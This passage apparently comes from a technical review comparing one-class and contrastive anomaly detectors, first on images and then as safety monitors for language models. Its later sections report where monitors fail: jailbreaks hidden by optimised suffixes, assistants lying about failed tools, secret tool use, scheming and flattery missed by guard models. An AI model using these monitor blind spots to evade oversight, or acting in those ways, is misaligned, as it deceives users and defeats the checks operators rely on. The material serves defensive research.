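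Even when complete collapse is prevented, a milder form of the problem remains. A feature that is the same for all photographs brings the dogs together just as well as one that is the same only for dogs. Without images of other things, the training objective can't favour the dog-specific feature.

The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. Deep SVDD had an average AUROC of 0.648, the same as a kernel SVDD that used compressed pixels and no learned features. With birds as the normal class, Deep SVDD scored 0.508, barely better than chance. The comparison slightly favoured the kernel method, because Ruff and colleagues used some test images to choose its kernel width. On handwritten digits, a much simpler problem, Deep SVDD averaged 0.948 and the kernel method 0.913.

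### Outlier exposure

An analyst who can't collect representative anomalies can still download millions of unrelated images. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained networks on such images and tested them on different kinds of anomaly.

In the main outlier exposure experiments, all the classes of a dataset were normal. One experiment started with a network that sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten classes, and an image counted as anomalous if the network's highest class probability was low. The network was then trained further to give all ten classes equal probability on images from the web. On test anomalies such as textures, house numbers and scenes, the average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978, and the false positive rate at 95% recall fell from 35% to 9.5%. Outlier exposure with sentences from Wikipedia also raised the AUROC of a classifier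 of newsgroup posts from 0.827 to 0.977.

Outlier exposure also reduced the tendency of density models to score unseen classes as more normal than the training data. One model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.158 for detecting house numbers, so it usually ranked them as more normal than CIFAR-10 images. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC to 0.758.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A set of 50,000 web images worked almost as well as a far larger one. When Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from another labelled dataset, average precision was 78.5% with ten outlier classes and 85.1% with 30, but adding classes beyond 30 barely helped. Normal images with added noise were useless as outliers, because the network learned to recognise the noise and got no better at detecting anything else.

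### Adding a few labelled anomalies

Sometimes an analyst has a few genuine anomalies, but only of one kind. Deep SAD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extends Deep SVDD to use them. For a normal image, the loss is still the squared distance from *c*. For a labelled anomaly, it is the inverse,

*1 / ‖φ(x) − c‖²*

so training pushes the anomaly away from *c* but doesn't require different anomalies to resemble one another.

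In the main experiment, all the labelled anomalies came from one of the nine anomalous classes, while the test used all nine. The table shows the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 for Deep SAD and for an ordinary classifier trained on the same images. The numbers of labelled anomalies were calculated from the proportions in the paper.

| Labelled anomalies | Share of training set | Deep SAD | Ordinary classifier |
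|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.609 | Not applicable |
| About 50 | 1% | 0.726 | 0.556 |
| About 260 | 5% | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| About 1,250 | 20% | 0.819 | 0.805 |

(The score without anomalies differs from the earlier 0.648 partly because the two papers prepared the images differently.)

Most of the gain must have come from better detection of the eight unseen classes. The labelled class makes up only a ninth of the test anomalies, so detecting it perfectly, with no other improvement, would have raised the average AUROC from 0.609 to only 0.652. With 260 labelled anomalies, the average AUROC on the unseen classes must have been at least 0.75.

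The ordinary classifier did much worse until it had over a thousand labelled anomalies. This supports the traditional view that a detector with a few unrepresentative negatives should still be built around a compact description of the normal class. On a small tabular dataset of heart-rhythm records, the classifier's AUROC was 0.392, well below chance, while a one-class SVM reached 0.845.

Hidden anomalies among the supposedly normal images reduced the benefit of labelled anomalies. When 20% of these images were anomalies and labelled anomalies made up 5% of the training set, Deep SAD's AUROC fell from 0.779 to 0.685 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.748 on pictures of clothing. The clothing result was below the 0.863 of a one-class SVM that used no labels.

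### How few random images are enough

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, found that an ordinary classifier does much better when its negatives are random photographs. They compared two detectors that used the same underlying network. One was an ordinary classifier, with a flat boundary between normal and outside images in the network's feature space. The other, a hypersphere classifier, used a spherical boundary. In its simplest form, it gives an image the following probability of being normal:

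*p(x) = exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)*

Without negatives, training this detector amounts to training Deep SVDD with *c* at the origin.

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) later added CSI, a stronger one-class method, to the comparison. CSI learns to map an image close to slightly altered copies of it and farther from heavily distorted copies and other images. In effect, it makes its own negatives from the normal class.

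| Method | Outside images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | None | 0.648 | 0.611 |
| CSI | None | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| Hypersphere classifier | Full collection | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| Ordinary classifier | Full collection | 0.961 | 0.977 |

The large gap between Deep SVDD and the classifiers therefore makes outside images look more useful than they are. The ordinary classifier beats CSI by only 0.018 on CIFAR-10, though by 0.061 on ImageNet-30.

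A small sample of outside images provided much of that benefit. With 64 random outside images on ImageNet-30, the ordinary classifier beat the previous state of the art, which also used outside images and scored 0.857. Liznerski and colleagues found that the ordinary classifier needed about 256 to beat CSI. The hypersphere classifier was better with very few outside images, but the ordinary classifier overtook it at about 8 on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet-30.

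Even a single class of negatives worked fairly well if there were enough images of it. For example, a classifier trained to distinguish cars from beavers was competitive as a car detector, although the test contained no beavers. In the toy example, a detector trained on dogs and cars failed on horses, accepting nearly all of them, because they were placed exactly where the contrast between dogs and cars gave no information. The earlier example with classes at right angles may be closer to these experiments. With one negative class, its detector ranked dogs above an unseen class well, with an AUROC of 0.977, but its default threshold was so loose that it accepted half of that class. Choosing the threshold to accept 95% of held-out dogs would reduce that share to 12%.

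### Why random photographs help

Ruff and colleagues suggest that photographs are unusually informative negatives because each one contains features at many scales, from fine texture to overall layout. To test this, they blurred the 64 outside images used for ImageNet-30, and the AUROC fell quickly even with slight blurring.

That result may also have another explanation. Because the normal images stayed sharp, the classifier could have learned that blurry images are anomalous, which doesn't help when the test anomalies are sharp. Liznerski and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the same filter to the normal, outside and test images. They used only one outside image, chosen to give the best result. Removing fine detail lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 0.777 to 0.775 for the hypersphere classifier and from 0.699 to 0.685 for the ordinary one. Results with one outside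 image may not apply to 64, but they weaken the case that fine detail is essential.

A simpler reason may be that random photographs resemble the test anomalies. Both mostly show everyday objects and scenes, so features that separate dogs from random photographs probably also separate dogs from horses. Uniform noise, which many one-class methods implicitly use as their reference, does not resemble the test anomalies.

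### Where random photographs do not help

If outside images help mainly because they resemble the test anomalies, they should help less when the anomalies look unlike random photographs. Liznerski and colleagues tested this on MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufactured items such as screws and bottles in which the anomalies are defects. With the full collection of outside images, the hypersphere classifier had an AUROC of about 0.70 and the ordinary classifier 0.66. A photograph of a cat, for example, provides little information about how a scratched screw differs from an intact one. A method based on a pretrained network scored about 0.99, although the training set contained only intact items.

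The benefit was also smaller for textures, where the ordinary classifier reached an AUROC of 0.733, compared with 0.568 for Deep SVDD. On handwritten digits, outside images improved the AUROC by less than 0.01. The hypersphere classifier did well on digits with a single outside image, but the ordinary classifier needed many.

Both detectors need more outside images to perform well when the normal class is varied, as when researchers treat nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the tenth as anomalous. This matters for safety monitors, because ordinary traffic is far more varied than images of a single class, such as dogs. But a few real anomalies may be especially useful when the normal class is varied. *Deep Random Projection Outlyingness for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2021) tested Deep SAD on pictures of clothing. When labelled anomalies made up 1% of the training set, the AUROC rose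 from 0.783 to 0.835 with three normal classes but only from 0.877 to 0.881 with one.

Small samples are also risky. Liznerski and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find the single outside images that gave the best and worst test results. For the ordinary classifier on ten ImageNet classes, the AUROC was 0.755 with the best image and 0.263 with the worst. An analyst couldn't run this search without labelled test anomalies, but could pick a bad image by chance.

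### Bias towards known anomalies

Training on labelled anomalies can do serious harm that average AUROC may not show. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) trained detectors with one kind of anomaly and measured recall separately for every other kind, at a fixed false positive rate. They compared Deep SVDD with Deep SAD, and obtained similar results with other pairs of methods.

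Labelled anomalies had the most uneven effects when they resembled the normal class. In one experiment, tops were normal and shirts were the labelled anomalies. Recall rose on pullovers, which resemble shirts, but stayed about the same or fell significantly on items unlike shirts, such as boots. The effect was larger in data on misuse of mobile-phone frequencies. Recall on the labelled type of misuse and a close variant rose from almost zero to over 93%, while recall on two other types dropped by over 50%.

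Labelled anomalies that looked unlike the normal class did little harm. When the labelled anomalies were sneakers instead of shirts, recall rose to at least 80% on sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and stayed fairly stable on the remaining classes. Using both shirts and sneakers raised recall on most classes, but recall on trousers still fell.

Deep SAD's loss may explain this. An anomaly far from *c* has a small loss and so little influence on training. One close to *c* has a large loss, and the network may have to change its features considerably to move it away. Features that separate shirts from tops may then gain weight at the expense of those that identify boots. So although difficult negatives are often the most useful for improving a contrastive boundary, they can do the most damage to a monitor that must also catch unfamiliar anomalies.

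These findings qualify Ruff and colleagues' conclusion that methods like Deep SAD should always be preferred when labels are available. Deep SAD can improve the average over nine anomalous classes while missing more of one class than it would without labels. An operator who cares most about rare but severe anomalies may not want that trade-off.

*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports a similar bias in ordinary classifiers. The normal images were red digits and 1s of any colour, and the anomalies were digits other than 1 in colours other than red. A classifier trained against a broad sample of outside images had an AUROC of 0.98, but one trained against a narrow subset of the true anomalies had only 0.75. In an example where that subset was blue, the classifier appeared to have learned what made blue digits anomalous, but not what made digits of other colours anomalous.

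### Shaping features and placing the boundary

In these experiments, negatives influence which features the network learns and determine where the boundary goes among those features. Comparing Deep SVDD with the two classifiers helps separate these effects.

Deep SVDD and the hypersphere classifier both use a spherical boundary, but only the hypersphere classifier trains on outside images as negatives. On CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD has an AUROC of 0.648 and the hypersphere classifier has 0.959. The ordinary classifier uses the same outside images with a flat boundary, and its AUROC is 0.961. Adding negatives therefore made a large difference, while changing the shape of the boundary made almost none. Some of the gap between Deep SVDD and the hypersphere classifier arises because the latter also trained on randomly altered copies of its images. Without these copies, its AUROC was still 0.918.

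This suggests that negatives help mainly by shaping the features on this test. Boundaries may still matter, because AUROC ignores the threshold and the test contains no inputs extremely far from the training images. An analyst can also use negatives to train the features and held-out normal examples to set the threshold, as in the example where acceptance of an unseen class fell from 50% to 12%.

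### Features from a large pretrained network

Most concept detectors use a trained, frozen network, so their negatives can't shape its features. If negatives helped mainly by shaping features, one-class detectors should do nearly as well as contrastive ones on a good frozen network. The CIFAR-10 results that Liznerski and colleagues collected partly support this.

| Detector | Starting network | Negatives for the detector | AUROC |
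|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | Trained on the normal class | None | 0.648 |
| DN2 (nearest neighbours) | Pretrained on ImageNet | None | 0.925 |
| PANDA (fine-tuned) | Pretrained on ImageNet | None | 0.962 |
| PANDA with outlier exposure | Pretrained on ImageNet | Outside images | 0.989 |
| CLIP without further training | Pretrained on images and text | The phrase "a photo of something" | 0.985 |
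| CLIP, fine-tuned as a classifier | Pretrained on images and text | Outside images | 0.996 |

Better features raised the AUROC from 0.648 to 0.925 without giving the detector any negatives. But the pretrained network had already learned to distinguish many kinds of object, including animals, so pretraining had supplied much of the contrast that negatives would otherwise provide. Negatives still helped the detector, as outlier exposure raised PANDA's AUROC from 0.962 to 0.989.

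Without further training, the CLIP detector uses no example images. It checks whether an image matches "a photo of a dog" better than "a photo of something". The second phrase acts as a very broad negative, so this is not a one-class detector in the usual sense. The approach depends on CLIP's text encoder representing the concept well, and it scored only 0.590 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.960 after fine-tuning against outside images.

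By 2022, the best methods scored almost the same on the standard image tests. On ImageNet-30, CLIP scored 0.9988 without further training and 0.9990 after fine-tuning with outside images. PANDA and the fine-tuned CLIP both change the network, so the table doesn't show how much negatives help when the features are frozen.

More recent evidence on frozen features comes from Chen and colleagues' comparison on the language model LLaMA3-8B, described at the start. Training with unsafe examples raised the AUROC only slightly but roughly doubled the share of unsafe cases caught at a 5% false positive rate. Even if a good frozen network contains the right features, a detector still has to find them among thousands of others, and negatives can help with that.

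## Language-model monitors that learn only normal behaviour

Researchers now apply the same methods to language models, using ordinary conversations instead of photographs of one class. Such a monitor needs no list of harms, but it may miss familiar ones and flag harmless requests just because they are new.

### The cost on familiar kinds of harm

Chen and colleagues fitted seven one-class methods to about 165,000 safe replies from each of six language models. They tested whether the methods could detect harmful answers, hateful language and successful jailbreaks from eight attack methods. For comparison, they also trained a linear probe with unsafe examples. The table shows the best one-class result in each column, with recall at a 5% false positive rate.

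| Model | One-class AUROC | Probe AUROC | One-class recall | Probe recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 69% | 96% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.937 | 0.972 | 46% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.942 | 0.993 | 64% | 96% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.925 | 0.990 | 73% | 95% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.904 | 0.983 | 64% | 94% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.794 | 0.982 | 36% | 88% |

On the five larger models, the AUROCs differed by only about 0.04 to 0.08, but the one-class monitors missed five to nine times as many unsafe replies as the probe. No one-class method was reliably the best. The one-class SVM had the highest recall on Ministral-8B but caught only 19% of unsafe replies on LLaMA3-8B. Deep SVDD did worse than chance on three of the six models.

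Some of the probe's advantage came from its inputs, which were the features of a sparse autoencoder. A linear probe on the ordinary activations of LLaMA3-8B had the same AUROC of 0.972, but its recall was 75% instead of 91%, still far above the best one-class method's 46%.

The one-class results also relied indirectly on unsafe examples, because Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by AUROC, which can't be computed without such examples. On Ministral-8B, their method based on distance to the nearest cluster of safe examples had an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters, but only 0.77 with 25 or 100. They did not tune the layer, but it could matter as much as the number of clusters. For jailbreaks on LLaMA3-8B, the same method had an AUROC of 0.956 at layer 25 and 0.799 at layer 24. An operator with only safe data would not know which of these settings to use.

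Chen and colleagues attribute the one-class monitor's lower AUROC to its not assuming that the unsafe inputs are known in advance. They report no test in which the probe had to detect a type of harm missing from its training data, which is where a one-class monitor should have the advantage. The comparison therefore shows that labelled examples help a lot in detecting the types of harm they represent, but it doesn't show which detector is better at detecting new types.

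### New but harmless inputs

The safe replies in that test came from the same sources as the safe replies used for fitting, and they included the models' own refusals of jailbreak attempts. This makes it harder for a monitor to succeed merely by recognising which dataset a reply came from, but it also means the 5% false positive rate applies only to the kinds of safe replies used for fitting.

Chen and colleagues therefore added two harmless datasets that the monitors had not seen, one of everyday situations to complete and one of ordinary requests for help. The next table gives results for the cluster-distance method before and after a correction that used a small labelled sample. Each threshold allows a 5% false-alarm rate on familiar safe replies.

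| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | New harmless inputs flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 73% | 1.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 16% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 83% | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 12% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 62% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 92% | 0.2% |

Before the correction, the AUROC was below 0.5 on three models, so the monitor usually ranked harmless replies as more suspicious than harmful ones. These AUROCs aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the negatives include the new harmless inputs. They are closer to what an operator would see after launching a product that people use in unexpected ways.

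The correction leaves the clusters alone and rescales the distances within them. If *s(x)* is the distance of an input from the centre of its cluster *c*, the new score is

*g(x) = a_c s(x) + b_c*

Logistic regression on the labelled sample fits *a_c* and *b_c* for each cluster. A penalty pulls the values for clusters with few labels towards those fitted to the whole sample. The values have to differ between clusters, because using one positive *a* and one *b* for all of them would leave the ranking of inputs unchanged. *a_c* can be negative, which helps in clusters where unsafe inputs are closer to the centre than safe ones.

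This works because unsafe inputs and new harmless inputs tend to fall into different clusters. Each model had between 50 and 200 clusters, but half of its unsafe inputs fell into two to nine of them. Half of the new harmless inputs fell into one to three, and the two groups of clusters did not overlap on any model. One cluster on LLaMA3-8B held 60,372 unsafe replies and 510 safe ones. Raising *b_c* for such a cluster flags nearly everything in it, almost regardless of distance.

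The corrected monitor is therefore contrastive, because it has learned where known attacks fall in the model's representations. It did about as well as the supervised probe, which had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.98 on the same test. The labelled sample contained 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% of the new harmless ones, roughly 3,100 and 540 examples. About ten examples of each kind were enough to raise the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.89. But the labelled examples came from the same harmless datasets and the same kinds of harm as the test, so the experiment shows that an operator can repair a monitor after new kinds of input appear, but not that the repaired monitor would handle the next new kind any better.

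Operators may loosen the threshold to stop false alarms instead of repairing the monitor. Chen and colleagues warn that this also reduces detection of unsafe inputs and could leave the system less safe than an ordinary classifier would.

### An easy test and a harder one

High scores for one-class monitors often come from tests in which the harmful and harmless inputs differ in more than harm. Hua and colleagues demonstrated this with models that take both images and text. They fitted a Gaussian to the activations of 414 harmless examples from a single dataset, MM-Vet, and measured each test input's Mahalanobis distance from it. The test inputs were the rest of MM-Vet and jailbreaks from three other collections. On the model LLaVA, this simple monitor had an AUROC of 0.994, while the best existing method they compared it with had 0.955.

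In this test, every harmless input comes from MM-Vet and every harmful one from somewhere else, so a detector that recognised only the style of MM-Vet's questions could do extremely well without representing harm. When Hua and colleagues plotted the activations along their two main directions of variation, the harmless and harmful datasets formed clearly separate clusters. With a wider range of datasets, the harmless and harmful activations overlapped substantially.

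They then examined JailDAM, a published one-class monitor that uses an autoencoder and embeddings from CLIP. After training on MM-Vet, it distinguished held-out MM-Vet examples from one collection of attacks with an AUROC of 0.913. Hua and colleagues added two harmless datasets that it had not seen, one of questions about medical images and the other of written instructions. The AUROC fell to 0.706. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 95% to 57%, while recall stayed near 95%. (Precision would have dropped somewhat anyway, because adding harmless inputs gives a monitor more opportunities for false alarms. AUROC does not depend on the number of inputs, so its decline is the better evidence.)

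| Inputs | Average reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Familiar harmless examples | 0.099 |
| Attacks | 0.158 |
| Questions about medical images | 0.166 |

By this measure, an ordinary question about an X-ray scores as slightly more suspicious than a jailbreak. The written instructions were also new to JailDAM, but it reconstructed them well, and Hua and colleagues attribute this to the instructions' simplicity. Density models make a similar mistake when they assign high likelihood to simple images. Such a monitor can therefore flag complicated harmless inputs and miss simple harmful ones.

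Hua and colleagues did not report the same test for their near-perfect Mahalanobis monitor, so the size of its decline is unknown, though it may be large. Mahalanobis distance on embeddings from FLAVA, a general model of images and text, had an AUROC of 0.977 on the easy test. On a harder benchmark, a logistic regression trained on FLAVA embeddings of both harmful and harmless examples reached only 0.617. If a classifier trained on both kinds of example does this poorly, the one-class monitor's success on the easy test probably had little to do with harm.

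### Measuring distance from attacks as well

The harder benchmark has several harmless and several harmful datasets, and most of the test datasets are absent from training. Two of them, XSTest and FigTxt, contain both harmless and harmful inputs. They supply 550 of the 1,000 harmless test inputs and 550 of the 900 harmful ones, so recognising which dataset an input came from is much less useful than before. The remaining attacks include a type that Hua and colleagues deliberately held out.

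Their proposed detector learns from 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful examples. A small neural network first reduces each activation from about 4,096 numbers to 256. Its training keeps examples from the same dataset close together and pushes the harmful and harmless averages apart. The detector then fits a Gaussian to each dataset and computes

*s(x) = (distance to the nearest harmless dataset) − (distance to the nearest harmful dataset)*

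Both distances are Mahalanobis distances. An unfamiliar medical question may be far from every harmless dataset, but if it is equally far from the attacks, the two distances cancel and the score stays near zero. A second version uses the distance to the 50th-nearest example of each kind instead of fitting Gaussians.

Hua and colleagues describe the score as an approximation to the log likelihood ratio. The approximation is loose because the score is a difference of distances, while the ratio for two Gaussians depends on squared distances. The two can rank inputs differently. An input with distances of 3 and 1 scores 2, which makes it more suspicious than an input with distances of 11 and 9.5, which scores 1.5. Half the difference of the squares reverses the order, giving 4 for the first input and 15.4 for the second. The simpler score may be safer here, since it gives less weight to small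 relative differences between distances when an input is far from everything known.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM, harmless examples only | 0.789 | 71% | 27% |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder for attacks | 0.915 | 93% | 24% |
| Difference of Mahalanobis distances on LLaVA | 0.986 | 97% | 15% |
| Difference of neighbour distances on LLaVA | 0.977 | 94% | 10% |

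The two versions of JailDAM use the same kind of autoencoder and the same embeddings, so comparing them shows the effect of subtracting one reconstruction error from the other, which raised the AUROC by about 0.13. Using activations from the monitored model raised it further. The learned reduction to 256 numbers also helped, but even without it the difference of Mahalanobis distances had an AUROC of 0.950.

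The false positive rates are still much too high for most uses. On Qwen2.5-VL, the version using Mahalanobis distances had a rate of around 25%. Hua and colleagues chose thresholds that balanced false positives against false negatives on data resembling the training set, and they suggest that an operator could choose a stricter threshold to keep false positives below 1%. But a threshold that gives 1% on familiar harmless inputs may give far more on unfamiliar ones, as happened with the one-class monitors. The rate also varied between training runs. On LLaVA, the Mahalanobis version averaged 15% over 20 runs, and the best run had 3%. Hua and colleagues suspect that 2,000 examples are too few to train the reducing network consistently.

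The detector also failed on multi-turn jailbreaks, a different kind of attack in which a user starts with innocent questions and asks for more harmful things as the conversation goes on. Neither version of the detector could catch these attacks without examples of them. With five to ten examples, detection improved dramatically, and performance on the original datasets held up. A few labelled examples can therefore reduce a contrastive detector's misses, much as they reduced the one-class monitor's false alarms.

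### Failures that developers did not anticipate

Testing on unforeseen harm is difficult because modern safety classifiers have already trained on so many known harms. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own classifiers on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. Their benchmark, called MOOD, tests these classifiers on seven kinds of failure that the set leaves out:

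- jailbreaks
- lying about tools that are missing or have failed
- secretly using tools, for example to send a user's data to someone else
- writing insecure code
- scheming to avoid detection
- extreme flattery and agreement
- trying to control the user

The classifiers are "guard models", which are language models trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe. They are contrastive, but they are not linear probes on a frozen network. To check that the failures were absent from the training data, Feng and colleagues had another language model search samples of it. That model usually flagged failures in fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those flags were mistakes.

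In one example of how a contrastive classifier can fail, the training conversations in which an assistant calls outside tools are all labelled "safe", and the calls always succeed. In the test, a call to add an item to a to-do list fails, but the assistant tells the user that it succeeded. The classifier labels this conversation safe because it has learned that tool calls are safe, and its training never required it to compare the assistant's statement with the error message. A one-class detector might flag the error message because none appeared in the tool-call conversations it was trained on.

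Feng and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of test, raising an alarm if a conversation looks either unsafe or unfamiliar. They set thresholds so that monitors rarely flagged familiar safe conversations. On average, a guard model alone caught 39% of the unforeseen failures. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, raised this to 45%. This was a larger gain than they got by using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters.

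Unlike the comparison on familiar harms, this is direct evidence that a one-class component can help with unforeseen harm. But the improvement is modest. The guard model missed 61% of the failures, and the additional detectors caught only about a tenth of those.

One reason may be that several of the failures look ordinary. For the scheming, flattering and controlling replies, Feng and colleagues took the user's messages from the same source as the training data and changed only the assistant's final reply. A flattering answer to a common question may be close to ordinary answers in activation space. A detector that measures unfamiliarity can catch it only if flattery changes the activation more than the usual differences in topic and wording do.

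### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues also tested the monitor on 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. Translation added no harm, so every alarm was false. With Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged 98.4% of the conversations. Including 20 Swahili examples in its data reduced this to 7.6%.

The initial failure is more serious when such conversations are more common. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of familiar safe traffic, and 1% of all safe traffic is in Swahili. If the monitor flags 98.4% of the Swahili conversations, false alarms roughly double, from 1% to 2% of safe traffic. An operator might accept this total, but Swahili speakers would find the service almost unusable. If the monitor flags only 7.6% of the Swahili conversations, the total falls to about 1.1%, although Swahili speakers still trigger far more than their share of false alarms.

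A simple calculation shows how so few examples could help. Suppose English conversations follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, and Swahili conversations follow the same distribution shifted by 30 units in one direction. The shift adds 900, on average, to the squared distance from the English mean. That is about ten times the standard deviation of this squared distance among English conversations, so the monitor would flag nearly all Swahili conversations.

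If the operator refits the Gaussian with Swahili making up 1% of the examples, say 20 out of 2,000, the mean barely moves, but the variance along the Swahili direction increases from 1 to about 10. The extra squared distance falls from 900 to about 89. At a threshold that flags 1% of English conversations, the monitor now flags about 9% of Swahili ones. If Swahili made up only 0.1% of the examples, the monitor would still flag nearly all Swahili conversations unless the operator gave the Swahili examples more weight.

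The repair also makes the monitor tolerate variation along the Swahili direction in harmful conversations. The squared distance of a Swahili jailbreak falls by the same 800 or so, and the monitor can detect it only if something else about it is unusual. The Swahili set in MOOD contains only safe conversations, so testing on it can show the fall in false alarms but not any accompanying fall in recall. The same trade-off applies whenever an operator adds unusual but harmless conversations to the normal class.

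### Transfer across 14 languages

Ganguly and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Trust The Typical*, reporting that a detector fitted only to safe English text transfers to more than 14 languages without retraining. Both results can be correct, because the two detectors use different representations.

The monitor in MOOD measures Mahalanobis distance in a language model's internal activations. These activations must encode the current language for the model to predict the next word, so a change of language can move them a long way. Ganguly and colleagues instead use text embeddings from a separate model. If that model gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, a harmless Swahili request lands near harmless English ones, and the detector doesn't need any Swahili in its training data.

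The choice of test can also create an apparent disagreement. Suppose harmless English texts have anomaly scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful ones have a mean of 3 with the same spread. In another language, both means are 5 points higher. The AUROC within that language is 0.983, as in English, because the gap between the means is unchanged. But a threshold that flags 1% of harmless English texts would flag 99.6% of harmless texts in the other language. MOOD's test with a fixed threshold is designed to expose this problem, which can't be detected by calculating AUROC separately for each language.

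An operator who wants to use a monitor in many languages should therefore ask for its false positive rate in each one at a single threshold. If the monitor's AUROC is high in every language, setting a separate threshold for each could still solve the problem. Using separate thresholds requires only a sample of harmless text in each language and a way to identify the language of an input.

If a benchmark takes harmful prompts from one collection and harmless ones from another, a detector can separate them by length, topic or style, as it could on the easy test of Hua and colleagues. Toxic social media posts, for example, differ from instructions to an assistant in many ways besides toxicity. The AUROC of 0.944 that Ganguly and colleagues obtained for separating toxic from harmless texts doesn't by itself rule this out. Their over-refusal tests are a better check because they use harmless prompts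 that sound harmful. The most convincing multilingual test would use translations of matched harmful and harmless prompts from the same collection, so that a detector couldn't rely on language or source.

### Unusual reasoning and deliberate evasion

A model can also behave abnormally on inputs that look almost the same as normal ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) studies models trained to answer questions correctly in one context and make systematic errors in another, where a name in the prompt sets the context. The detectors learn from a model's internal features in the trusted context, then have to flag cases where the model produces its answers differently.

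Some detectors separated the two contexts very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The study concludes that such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests. Separating the two contexts is harder than distinguishing a jailbreak from a mathematics exercise, because the questions can be the same. It is also closer to what a developer would want from a deception monitor, since deception may leave few traces in the text.

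Attackers can also choose inputs that a monitor accepts. Chen and colleagues tested their cluster-distance monitor against an attack that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to LLaMA3-8B and 47 of 50 to Qwen2-1.5B, and the monitor flagged none of them. The attacker had full access to the language model but tried only to stop it from refusing, not to lower the anomaly score. An attack designed to evade the monitor should therefore do at least as well.

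This failure is a reason to doubt that new attacks will automatically look abnormal. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to new harmful inputs from people who are not adapting to the defence, and they do not recommend using one-class monitors alone.

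## Probes for named concepts in vision and language models

An analyst who can name a concept and collect examples of it can train a contrastive probe instead of relying on how unfamiliar an input is. Even if the probe is highly accurate on held-out examples, it may have learned something that accompanies the concept in the data rather than the concept itself.

### Detecting horses without training on any

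*Probing the Probes* tests this possibility with ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, including cars, dogs and buildings. For each kind, the researchers trained an ordinary probe by logistic regression on 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. They ran it on further images without the object until it had wrongly accepted 50 of them. Then they trained a second probe, treating those 50 false positives as positive examples and reusing the original 50 negatives.

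The second "horse" probe was therefore trained without any pictures of horses. These probes still distinguished images with the object from images without it, averaging 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

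A probe trained against random negatives can rely on anything that usually accompanies the concept. Suppose that grass appears in 80% of horse photographs but only 20% of random ones. A detector that recognised only grass would be 80% accurate. Testing it on more random negatives wouldn't expose the problem, because the same shortcut works there too. If the analyst instead chose negatives that showed grass as often as the horse photographs did, the grass detector's accuracy would be 50%, and training would not favour the use of grass.

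The researchers found signs of such shortcuts. Images generated to strongly activate the "car" probe contained road and vegetation. Many "building" probes responded to the upper corners of a photograph, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

However, the 74% figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems. A probe's false positives lie farther along its direction than other negatives do, so a new probe trained to separate the two groups tends to reproduce that direction even if it was right to begin with. The toy example has no grass or other misleading feature that occurs with the concept. Its dog-versus-car probe accepts 2.3% of cars, whose average position is (2.37, 0). A new probe that separates those cars from ordinary cars, with its boundary halfway between the two means, distinguishes dogs from cars with 94% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for the original probe.

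The similarity of 0.62 also comes partly from using the same 50 negatives for both probes. When sampling noise dominates, two difference-of-means directions that share negatives have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 if their positives are unrelated and each probe has as many positives as negatives. The sink and toilet probes probably didn't share negatives, since ordinary probes for different objects had an average similarity of only 0.086.

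A test with altered backgrounds gives better evidence. The researchers replaced the background of each test image with a random image that didn't contain the object. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for logistic regression and from 80% to 54% for difference of means. Some of this drop may be because the composite images looked unnatural. But probes trained to mark where the object is fell only from 63% to 59%, so the unnatural look probably doesn't explain most of the larger drop. The most robust variant, which also used the same weights at every position in the image, reached only 61% on the altered images.

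More training data improved logistic regression but not difference of means. If a background feature appears in 99 of 100 positives, the one exception barely changes their average. Logistic regression can learn more from that exception because it gives difficult examples the most influence. Difference of means describes how activations change when the concept is present (a pattern), not how to weight them to detect the concept (a filter), so it includes whatever regularly accompanies the concept.

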